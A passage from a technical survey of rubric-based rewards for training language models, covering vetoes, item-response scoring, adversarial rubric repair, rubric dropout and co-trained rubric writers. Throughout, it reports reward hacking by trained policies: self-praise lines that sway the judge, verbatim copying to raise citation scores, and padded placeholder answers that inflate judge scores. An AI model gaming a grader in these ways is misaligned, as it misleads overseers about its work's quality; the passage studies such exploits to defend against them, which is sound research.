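A veto reaches further than a group, because no other part of the rubric can make up for the fault. *V-Rubrics*, the method for questions about images, gives half of the reward for a correct final answer and half for the weighted rubric score. If the judge confirms that the answer has committed one of the listed pitfalls, it loses both. In effect the reward is

$$R=v\left(\tfrac{1}{2}R_{\mathrm{ans}}+\tfrac{1}{2}R_{\mathrm{rub}}\right)$$

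where *v* is 0 after a confirmed pitfall and 1 otherwise. An answer that reaches the right result and earns 80% of the rubric points scores 0.9, or 0 if it also describes an object that the rubric lists as a likely hallucination.

With rubric rewards, the average score on four general and academic image benchmarks was 67.74, compared with 66.25 when only the final answer counted. Both rubric variants include the veto, so this comparison doesn't measure how much the veto contributes.

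A veto makes the reward depend heavily on a single verdict. In this system the judge reads the answer and the criterion but never sees the image, so a mistaken pitfall in the rubric can remove a correct answer's entire reward. Groups are also sensitive to errors. If a judge checks eight criteria separately and wrongly rejects 5% of those that an answer meets, an answer that meets all eight passes the group only 66% of the time. Under a weighted sum, the same errors would lower its score by 5% on average. Vetoes and large groups therefore suit faults that a judge can recognise reliably, such as a dose outside a stated range, better than faults that are harder to judge, such as a lack of empathy.

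Sometimes one criterion makes sense only if another is met. An answer to the bicarbonate question could explain well why the first correction should be partial, then recommend the full 780 mEq anyway. Adding up the criterion scores would still give credit for the explanation. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, Lv and colleagues (2026) call this problem *false credit propagation*. They use a graph to record which criteria are prerequisites for others, so that they can withhold credit when a prerequisite fails.

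For the bicarbonate rubric, the safe dose would be a prerequisite for the explanation. An answer with the explanation but the wrong dose would earn nothing for either, while one with the right dose but no explanation would keep the five points for the dose. If the two criteria were grouped instead, the second answer would lose those five points. The graph is more precise than grouping, but someone has to annotate the relations for every rubric. ProRubric avoids this annotation.

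### Verdicts as evidence of quality

Yet another approach borrows from the scoring of school tests. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, treat every verdict as evidence about a single hidden quality *z* of the answer. Their method, Rubric Response Theory, gives each criterion a difficulty $b_j$ and a discrimination $a_j$, which measures how sharply the criterion separates good answers from poor ones. The probability that an answer of quality *z* meets criterion *j* is

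$$P_j(z)=\Phi\bigl(a_j(z-b_j)\bigr)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1. A small network predicts both numbers from the text of the prompt and the criterion, and training updates it with new verdicts. The reward is the value of *z* that best explains all the verdicts on an answer, given a prior assumption that quality is normally distributed around zero.

Suppose a rubric has an easy, a medium and a hard criterion, with difficulties of −1, 0 and 1. Each criterion has a discrimination of 1, and the prior has a standard deviation of 1.

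| Criteria met | Equal-weight sum | Estimated quality |
|---|---|---|
| Easy and medium | 0.67 | 0.34 |
| Medium and hard | 0.67 | 0.25 |
| Hard only | 0.33 | −0.25 |
| Easy only | 0.33 | −0.34 |

The sum gives the same score to answers that meet the same number of criteria, while the model can score them differently. A good answer loses more for missing an easy criterion, because that is surprising, and a poor answer gains more for meeting a hard one. The resulting reward has no fixed range, though the prior pulls it towards zero.

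Yazdani and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B on four sets of prompts, with GPT-5.5 as the judge. With their method, the policy met 75.1% of the criteria on average, compared with 73.4% for GRPO with the weighted sum. With two other base models the difference was 0.2 points or less, and each result comes from one training run. Their method also produced shorter answers in every comparison. It can save money by estimating which criteria would be most informative and having the judge check only those. When the judge checked half of the criteria, the policy did about as well as ordinary GRPO with all of them.

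These scores measure how many criteria the policy meets, so they resemble coverage and don't show whether appropriateness suffers. The model doesn't use the rubric's points and instead weights each criterion by how much it reveals about general quality. A rare but dangerous mistake that appears equally often in good and poor answers would therefore count for little. Meeting some criteria can also still make up for failing others, because each additional criterion met raises the estimate when the other verdicts stay the same.

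How well the method resists judge errors depends on the pattern of those errors. Yazdani and colleagues deliberately corrupted the verdicts and compared the resulting advantages with those from clean criterion scores. The estimated quality stayed closer to the clean result than a simple count did when the errors affected only some of the criteria, but the simple count stayed closer when the judge was too lenient towards long answers.

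## Changing the rubric to resist exploitation

No rule for combining verdicts can deduct points for a fault that no criterion covers, so developers can also change the criteria. They can search for loopholes before training, add rules against tricks they have seen, hide part of the rubric at each step, or write new criteria as the policy changes.

### Looking for loopholes before training

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, give a simple example of a loophole. A language model wrote a rubric for a question about the capital of France, and the rubric checked only whether the answer named Paris. An answer that named Paris but placed it in Asia got full marks. Their method, RubricArmor, searches for such answers before training starts. For each prompt, language models in different roles repeat these steps:

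1. An attacker reads the prompt and the rubric, then writes a complete answer that should meet every criterion but fail the task. It also describes the answer's defect.
2. The judge grades the answer. The attack continues only if the answer gets full marks.
3. A quality judge, which sees neither the rubric nor the scores, decides whether the defect is real and does substantial harm.
4. A repair model revises the rubric to catch the defect.
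5. The judge grades the same answer again. The revision takes effect only if the answer now misses a criterion and a reviewer finds the other valid criteria intact.

The loop runs for at most seven rounds and stops early after three in a row without an accepted revision.

In the bicarbonate example, an attacker could submit Answer C, which got full marks despite its invented drug warning. If the quality judge rated the warning as harmful enough, the repair model would add a criterion against it. A criterion against only that warning would not penalize other invented warnings. A criterion against any false statement about the patient's medication would cover more but be harder to judge.

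Yang and colleagues measured rubric quality by how often a rubric gave the better of two answers the higher score. Averaged over nine test sets, accuracy was 70.1% for rubrics written directly from the prompt and 77.1% after the attacks and repairs. The refinement method from *Chasing the Tail*, which compares strong answers, reached 74.0%. Accuracy was only 71.7% when the attacker described possible defects instead of writing a flawed answer, and 72.8% when it wrote answers without deliberate defects. The rubrics hardly grew, so the gain did not come from having more criteria.

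Yang and colleagues then trained three Qwen policies with GRPO on rubrics for 2,000 real user prompts. With GPT-4.1 as the evaluator, the policies trained on RubricArmor's rubrics did best in 13 of 15 comparisons, though some leads were small. For Qwen3-4B, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 40.0% to 42.4%, about 0.3 points more than with the best alternative. The RubricArmor policies also had the highest average scores on HealthBench-Hard, whose physician-written criteria were not used in training.

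The researchers call these results indirect evidence of less reward hacking. Grading the policies with a reference judge throughout a long run would give more direct evidence, because it would show whether quality still peaked and then fell. The attacks are only guesses about what a policy will do. One language model filled the roles of attacker, quality judge, repairer and reviewer, so a defect it can't detect is likely to survive every round. If the quality judge is wrong about a defect, the error may enter the rubric.

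### Rules against known tricks

A developer who finds a policy exploiting a rubric can write a rule against that behaviour. Huang and colleagues reported one such case in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (2025), which Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues also describe in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025). Policies trained on rubrics began to praise their own answers, with sentences such as "The following advice is the most relevant", and this often led the judge to mark the answer as relevant. Huang and colleagues responded with a rubric that checks for flattery and self-praise. An answer that fails it can lose the rest of its reward.

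The 2025 technical report on Moonshot AI's language model Kimi K2 contains two similar rules. An answer must not open by complimenting the user or the question, and it must not explain why it is good. *AdvancedIF* (He et al., 2025), which trains models to follow complicated instructions, takes a related approach. According to *Rubric Dropout*, it adds a fixed set of negative criteria that penalise known failures.

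For such a rule to work, the penalty has to outweigh what the trick earns. Suppose the trick adds α to the score and costs *c* elsewhere, and the judge notices it with probability *q* and deducts λ. By the earlier reasoning about biased judges, the habit spreads as long as

$$\alpha>c+q\lambda$$

If self-praise adds 0.10 to the score, lowers it nowhere else and is detected 60% of the time, the deduction must exceed 0.17 to outweigh the gain. A veto works at a much lower detection rate. For an answer that scores 0.90 with the undeserved credit included, a veto outweighs the gain once the judge detects self-praise more than about 11% of the time. False alarms do as much harm here as with any other veto.

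A separate rule against self-praise is worthwhile because self-praise did the most damage of the four biases injected in the CHERRL experiments. But the best measurement of an added penalty, in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, is for a much broader criterion on scope and suitability. There is less evidence for narrow rules, and each stops only a trick that somebody has already noticed.

### Hiding part of the rubric

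Shan and Shao describe reward hacking as overfitting to one brittle version of a rubric. A common remedy for overfitting in neural networks is dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training so that the network can't depend on any one of them. Rubric Dropout, a method from Scale AI, does the same with criteria. At each training step:

1. The judge grades every answer on the full rubric in a single call.
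2. A program picks some criteria at random to ignore, typically 30% to 50% of them, and always keeps at least three.
3. The reward is the weighted fraction of the remaining criteria that the answer meets.
4. GRPO compares the answers to the same prompt and updates the policy.

In symbols, the reward is

$$\tilde r(x,y)=\frac{\sum_k m_k\,w_k\,c_k(x,y)}{\sum_k m_k\,w_k}$$

where $m_k$ is 1 if the program keeps criterion *k* and 0 if not. The list of ones and zeros is called the mask. The program draws a new mask at every step, but evaluation always uses the full rubric. The method needs no extra judge calls.

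Here is what happens to Answers A and B from the bicarbonate example when the program drops one of the four criteria:

| Dropped criterion | Answer A (dangerous dose) | Answer B (safe dose) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Applies the formula correctly | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Explains the partial correction | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| Uses the patient's values accurately | 0.36 | 0.64 |

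All the answers to a prompt must share one mask, so that identical answers always get the same score. Suppose the group contained two copies of Answer B. If the program dropped the formula criterion for one copy and the dose criterion for the other, they would score 0.75 and 0.33, and GRPO would reinforce one and discourage the other.

The researchers show that dropout shrinks an answer's average lead in points but doesn't reverse it. In this example, Answer B leads by one point under the full rubric and by an average of 0.75 points when one criterion is missing. But they acknowledge that their calculation applies before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. In a group of only these two answers, the division gives the winner the same advantage however large its lead. Each answer wins under two of the four masks, so on average training doesn't move the policy towards the safe dose.

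A lead spread over several criteria is more likely to survive dropout. Answer C, which meets all four criteria, beats Answer B whichever criterion the program drops. Suppose one answer leads another by four points and the program drops each criterion with probability 0.5. A lead that rests on a single criterion disappears half the time, while a lead that rests on four criteria worth a point each disappears in one of 16 draws on average. The researchers suggest that dropout therefore slows exploits of single criteria more than general improvement, but they offer this as an intuition, not an established mechanism.

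Dropout removes vital criteria as readily as exploited ones, and Answer C still loses no points for its invented warning. The researchers mention, but did not test, a variant in which some criteria are never dropped. The criterion for the recommended dose would be an obvious one to keep.

### What dropout changed

The researchers trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on RubricHub's medical and science prompts, with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. Every 20 steps, the policy answered prompts from HealthBench-Hard or ResearchQA, and both GPT-4o-mini and a reference judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the answers. Claude cost about 20 times as much as GPT-4o-mini, so it graded only the evaluations.

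Without dropout, Claude's score for the largest medical policy peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score for it reached 72%. In science, Claude's score fell 21.5 points from its peak by step 600. By then, the answers were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, and all of them reached the length limit.

The table gives Claude's average scores over steps 400 to 600, with none, about 30% or about 50% of the criteria dropped.

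| Policy size | Medicine: none | Medicine: 30% | Medicine: 50% | Science: none | Science: 30% | Science: 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 28.2 | 29.2 | **30.1** | 50.4 | 56.8 | **57.4** |
| 4 billion | 23.2 | 23.9 | **26.2** | 41.6 | **47.0** | 43.7 |
| 1.7 billion | 16.3 | **18.0** | 16.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | **37.8** |

Dropout raised scores by up to 3 points in medicine and 7 in science. The science results are more convincing because scores rose in all six comparisons. The researchers repeated only one of the medicine runs with dropout, the one that gained 3 points. The repeat averaged 23.1, compared with 23.2 without dropout, so differences of one to three points between single runs could be chance.

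Scores still declined with dropout. The largest science policy fell 16.4 points from its peak when half the criteria were dropped, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. The peaks were similar, at 69.8 and 67.5. Stopping the ordinary run at its peak would have produced a policy that scored about ten points higher than the late average with dropout. Dropout mainly helps developers who train for too long, so the stopping signals described earlier remain useful.

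The gains were largest on criteria that require substance. At step 600, the largest science policy met 55.9% of the criteria that required a comparison if half the rubric was dropped in training, and 41.9% without dropout. GPT-4o-mini also gave less undeserved credit, as the share of science criteria that it accepted and Claude rejected fell from 43.4% to 34.7%. But when 60% of the rubric was dropped, the medical score late in training was slightly lower than with no dropout.

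### Near-duplicates and reweighting

Many generated rubrics repeat the same requirement. One medical rubric concerns nursemaid's elbow, an injury in small children in which a forearm bone slips partly out of place. Three of its 16 criteria require the answer to state, in different words, that the injury becomes much rarer after the age of five. If the program drops each criterion with probability 0.5, all three are dropped only 12.5% of the time, and the policy still earns credit for the same statement the rest of the time.

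Block Dropout uses a program to group criteria with similar wording before training, then drops whole groups during training. If *r* criteria repeat a requirement, the chance of removing that requirement entirely rises from $f^r$ to *f*, where *f* is the dropout rate. In six comparisons with ordinary dropout, Block Dropout scored between 0.8 and 2.8 points higher. The 2.8-point lead comes from the four-billion-parameter medical policy, for which the researchers ran each method twice and compared the later runs. In the earlier runs, Block Dropout scored 25.1 and ordinary dropout scored 26.2.

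POW3R, which Tyagi and colleagues proposed in 2026, changes the weights instead. It gives more weight to criteria on which the answers in a group differ most. If a share *p* of the answers meets a criterion, the variance of its verdicts is *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest when half of them meet it. This focuses training on criteria that still separate the answers, which is useful when others are saturated. But if half the answers meet a criterion through an exploit and the rest fail it, the verdicts also differ, and POW3R would give that criterion more weight.

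In the *Rubric Dropout* experiments, the largest medical policy did slightly worse with POW3R than with unchanged rubrics, averaging 27.0 late in training compared with 28.2. The POW3R run also received more undeserved credit than any other run. But the difference in score is smaller than the difference between the two repeated dropout runs, and the researchers left out parts of POW3R, including the smoothing of weights over time.

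Yazdani and colleagues found that POW3R beat ordinary GRPO by about 0.9 points, measured by how much of the rubric the policy satisfied according to GPT-5.5. The two results are compatible because reweighting may help a policy learn a rubric faster and, with a weak judge, also learn the judge's mistakes faster.

### New criteria from the policy's own answers

Dropout only removes criteria, so it can't supply a missing one. Rezaei and colleagues, also at Scale AI, add criteria while the policy trains. In their example, the prompt is a question about how to test for carbon dioxide, and the rubric gives nine points for mentioning that limewater turns milky. Two answers get full marks, but one adds the useful fact that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, while the other adds a correct but irrelevant remark about solubility. Comparing the two can show what else the rubric should reward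 or discourage.

Before each update, the current policy and a control model write answers to the same prompt. The control can be the starting model or the policy from the previous step. OpenAI's o3-mini compares eight pairs of answers, lists differences that the rubric doesn't cover, and turns them into weighted criteria. After merging duplicates, the system adds about eight new criteria to the human-written rubric for that step's grading.

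Rezaei and colleagues justify the method with a bound on how wrong an update can be. Let $g_U$ be the update that the complete set of true criteria would give, $g_R$ the update from the rubric, and $w_I$ the weights of the criteria missing from it. Then

$$\|g_U-g_R\|_2\le\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta\|^2}\;\|w_I\|_1$$

Adding a criterion from the true set that the rubric was missing lowers the right-hand side of the bound. But the bound is not guaranteed to hold if the new criterion is mistaken, because the proof assumes that every criterion in the rubric belongs to the true set.

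The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and report improvements of up to 8% over training with the human-written rubrics alone. They evaluated it partly on held-out prompts with fixed rubrics that contained none of the new criteria, so higher scores there could not result from changes in the test.

DR Tulu, the deep research agent mentioned earlier, is trained with a similar scheme (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025). GPT-4.1 first writes a rubric from search results, so the rubric can include facts that the policy may lack. These initial criteria stay in place throughout training. At each step, GPT-4.1 also reads the sampled answers and their search records and proposes new criteria, both positive and negative. For instance, if a policy raises its citation score by copying passages word for word from its sources, a negative criterion can penalise the copying.

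To keep the list short, a program deletes new criteria on which all the sampled answers get the same score, then keeps the remaining ones whose scores vary most. A criterion with identical scores wasn't affecting the GRPO update at that step. But if the policy stops copying, the program may delete the criterion against copying, and GPT-4.1 would have to detect copying again if it returned.

The agent's scores on four benchmarks were 6.4 to 16.0 points higher after reinforcement learning. These gains include the effects of reinforcement learning itself and of separate rewards for format, searching and citations, so they don't measure how much changing the rubric contributed.

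### Training the rubric writer too

EvoRubrics, a method from Ding and colleagues, trains both the policy and the model that writes the rubrics. The two share one base model, with a small set of additional parameters for each role. For every prompt, the policy writes four answers and the rubric writer produces four rubrics. DeepSeek-V3.2 grades each answer by each rubric, and an answer's reward is its average score across the four rubrics.

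The writer has a reward of its own, with four equally weighted parts:

- how widely the rubric's scores spread over the answers
- how different the rubric's criteria are from one another
- how closely the rubric resembles one written by physicians
- how much an answer improves, judged by the physicians' rubric, when the policy revises it with the new rubric

Ding and colleagues trained Qwen3 models on HealthBench prompts. The table shows HealthBench-Hard scores as percentages of the available points, and FollowBench scores as percentages of instructions for which the policy obeyed every constraint. Calls and hours are for training.

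| Rubrics | HealthBench-Hard, 4B | HealthBench-Hard, 8B | FollowBench, 4B | FollowBench, 8B | Calls per step | Hours, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 23.8 | 34.3 | 38.8 | 59.3 | | |
| Physicians', fixed | 27.8 | 38.3 | 32.5 | 58.3 | 32 | 33.9 |
| Online elicitation | 8.0 | 37.7 | 23.7 | 60.7 | 40 | 42.7 |
| EvoRubrics | **36.6** | **42.3** | **53.9** | **63.0** | about 80 | 60.5 |

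EvoRubrics did best on both tests, but it took 78% longer than training with fixed rubrics. Each of its steps covered four prompts instead of eight, so it took about 3.6 times as long per prompt. Online elicitation added 26% to the training time and did not improve results on HealthBench-Hard.

Ding and colleagues' poor results for online elicitation don't refute those of Rezaei and colleagues, because Ding and colleagues tested a different version. In the original, the new criteria apply to one step. Ding and colleagues let them accumulate, so a mistaken criterion can affect many later updates. Their count of calls also implies one comparison request per prompt instead of eight.

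The gains for EvoRubrics also need confirmation. DeepSeek-V3.2 both supplied the rewards and graded answers on HealthBench-Hard, and each experiment ran only once. Answers could not exceed 1,024 tokens, which limits padding. The policy trained for a single pass through 4,000 prompts, so it had less time to exploit the judge than in the long runs of the dropout study.

### When the policy and the rubric drift together

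A rubric writer that learns from its own rewards can be exploited too. EvoRubrics rewards the writer for rubrics that spread the scores, but a spread doesn't have to reflect quality. If only some answers contain self-praise, a criterion on which self-praise misleads the judge into giving higher scores will separate the answers well. Training then reinforces both the policy's self-praise and the writer's use of that criterion. Ding and colleagues warn that training the policy and the writer from the same base model may amplify shared biases or lead the writer towards narrow criteria.

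They also trained a four-billion-parameter version without the physicians' rubrics. Its score on HealthBench-Hard was still 34.0, close to the 36.6 of the full method, but its FollowBench score was only 34.5, compared with 53.9. The policy had improved at the kind of task it trained on and lost ability elsewhere. (Training on fixed physicians' rubrics also hurt FollowBench, so a moving rubric isn't the only possible cause.)

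The rubric writer also changed. Ding and colleagues had a judge use its rubrics to pick the better of two answers in several subjects. When the judge used these rubrics instead of the base model's, its accuracy rose from 28.8% to 53.8% on safety questions but fell from 54.0% to 45.2% on instruction-following questions. They attribute this to the emphasis on safety in the medical data.

Drift is hard to see in the training reward because a score of 0.7 at step 400 comes from different criteria than a score of 0.7 at step 100. The reward may fall because the rubric has become stricter, or rise because it has become easier to exploit. Developers therefore need a test with a fixed rubric and, preferably, a judge that isn't used in training.

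Another approach is to tie the changing rubric to something fixed, such as the physicians' rubrics in EvoRubrics or the reference panel in MetaRubric. *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses questions that have an answer key, so it combines the score from its changing rubric with a reward for answering correctly. It also adds a penalty that grows with the length of the reasoning, because rewarding a policy for meeting more criteria encourages it to write more, even when the criteria keep changing.
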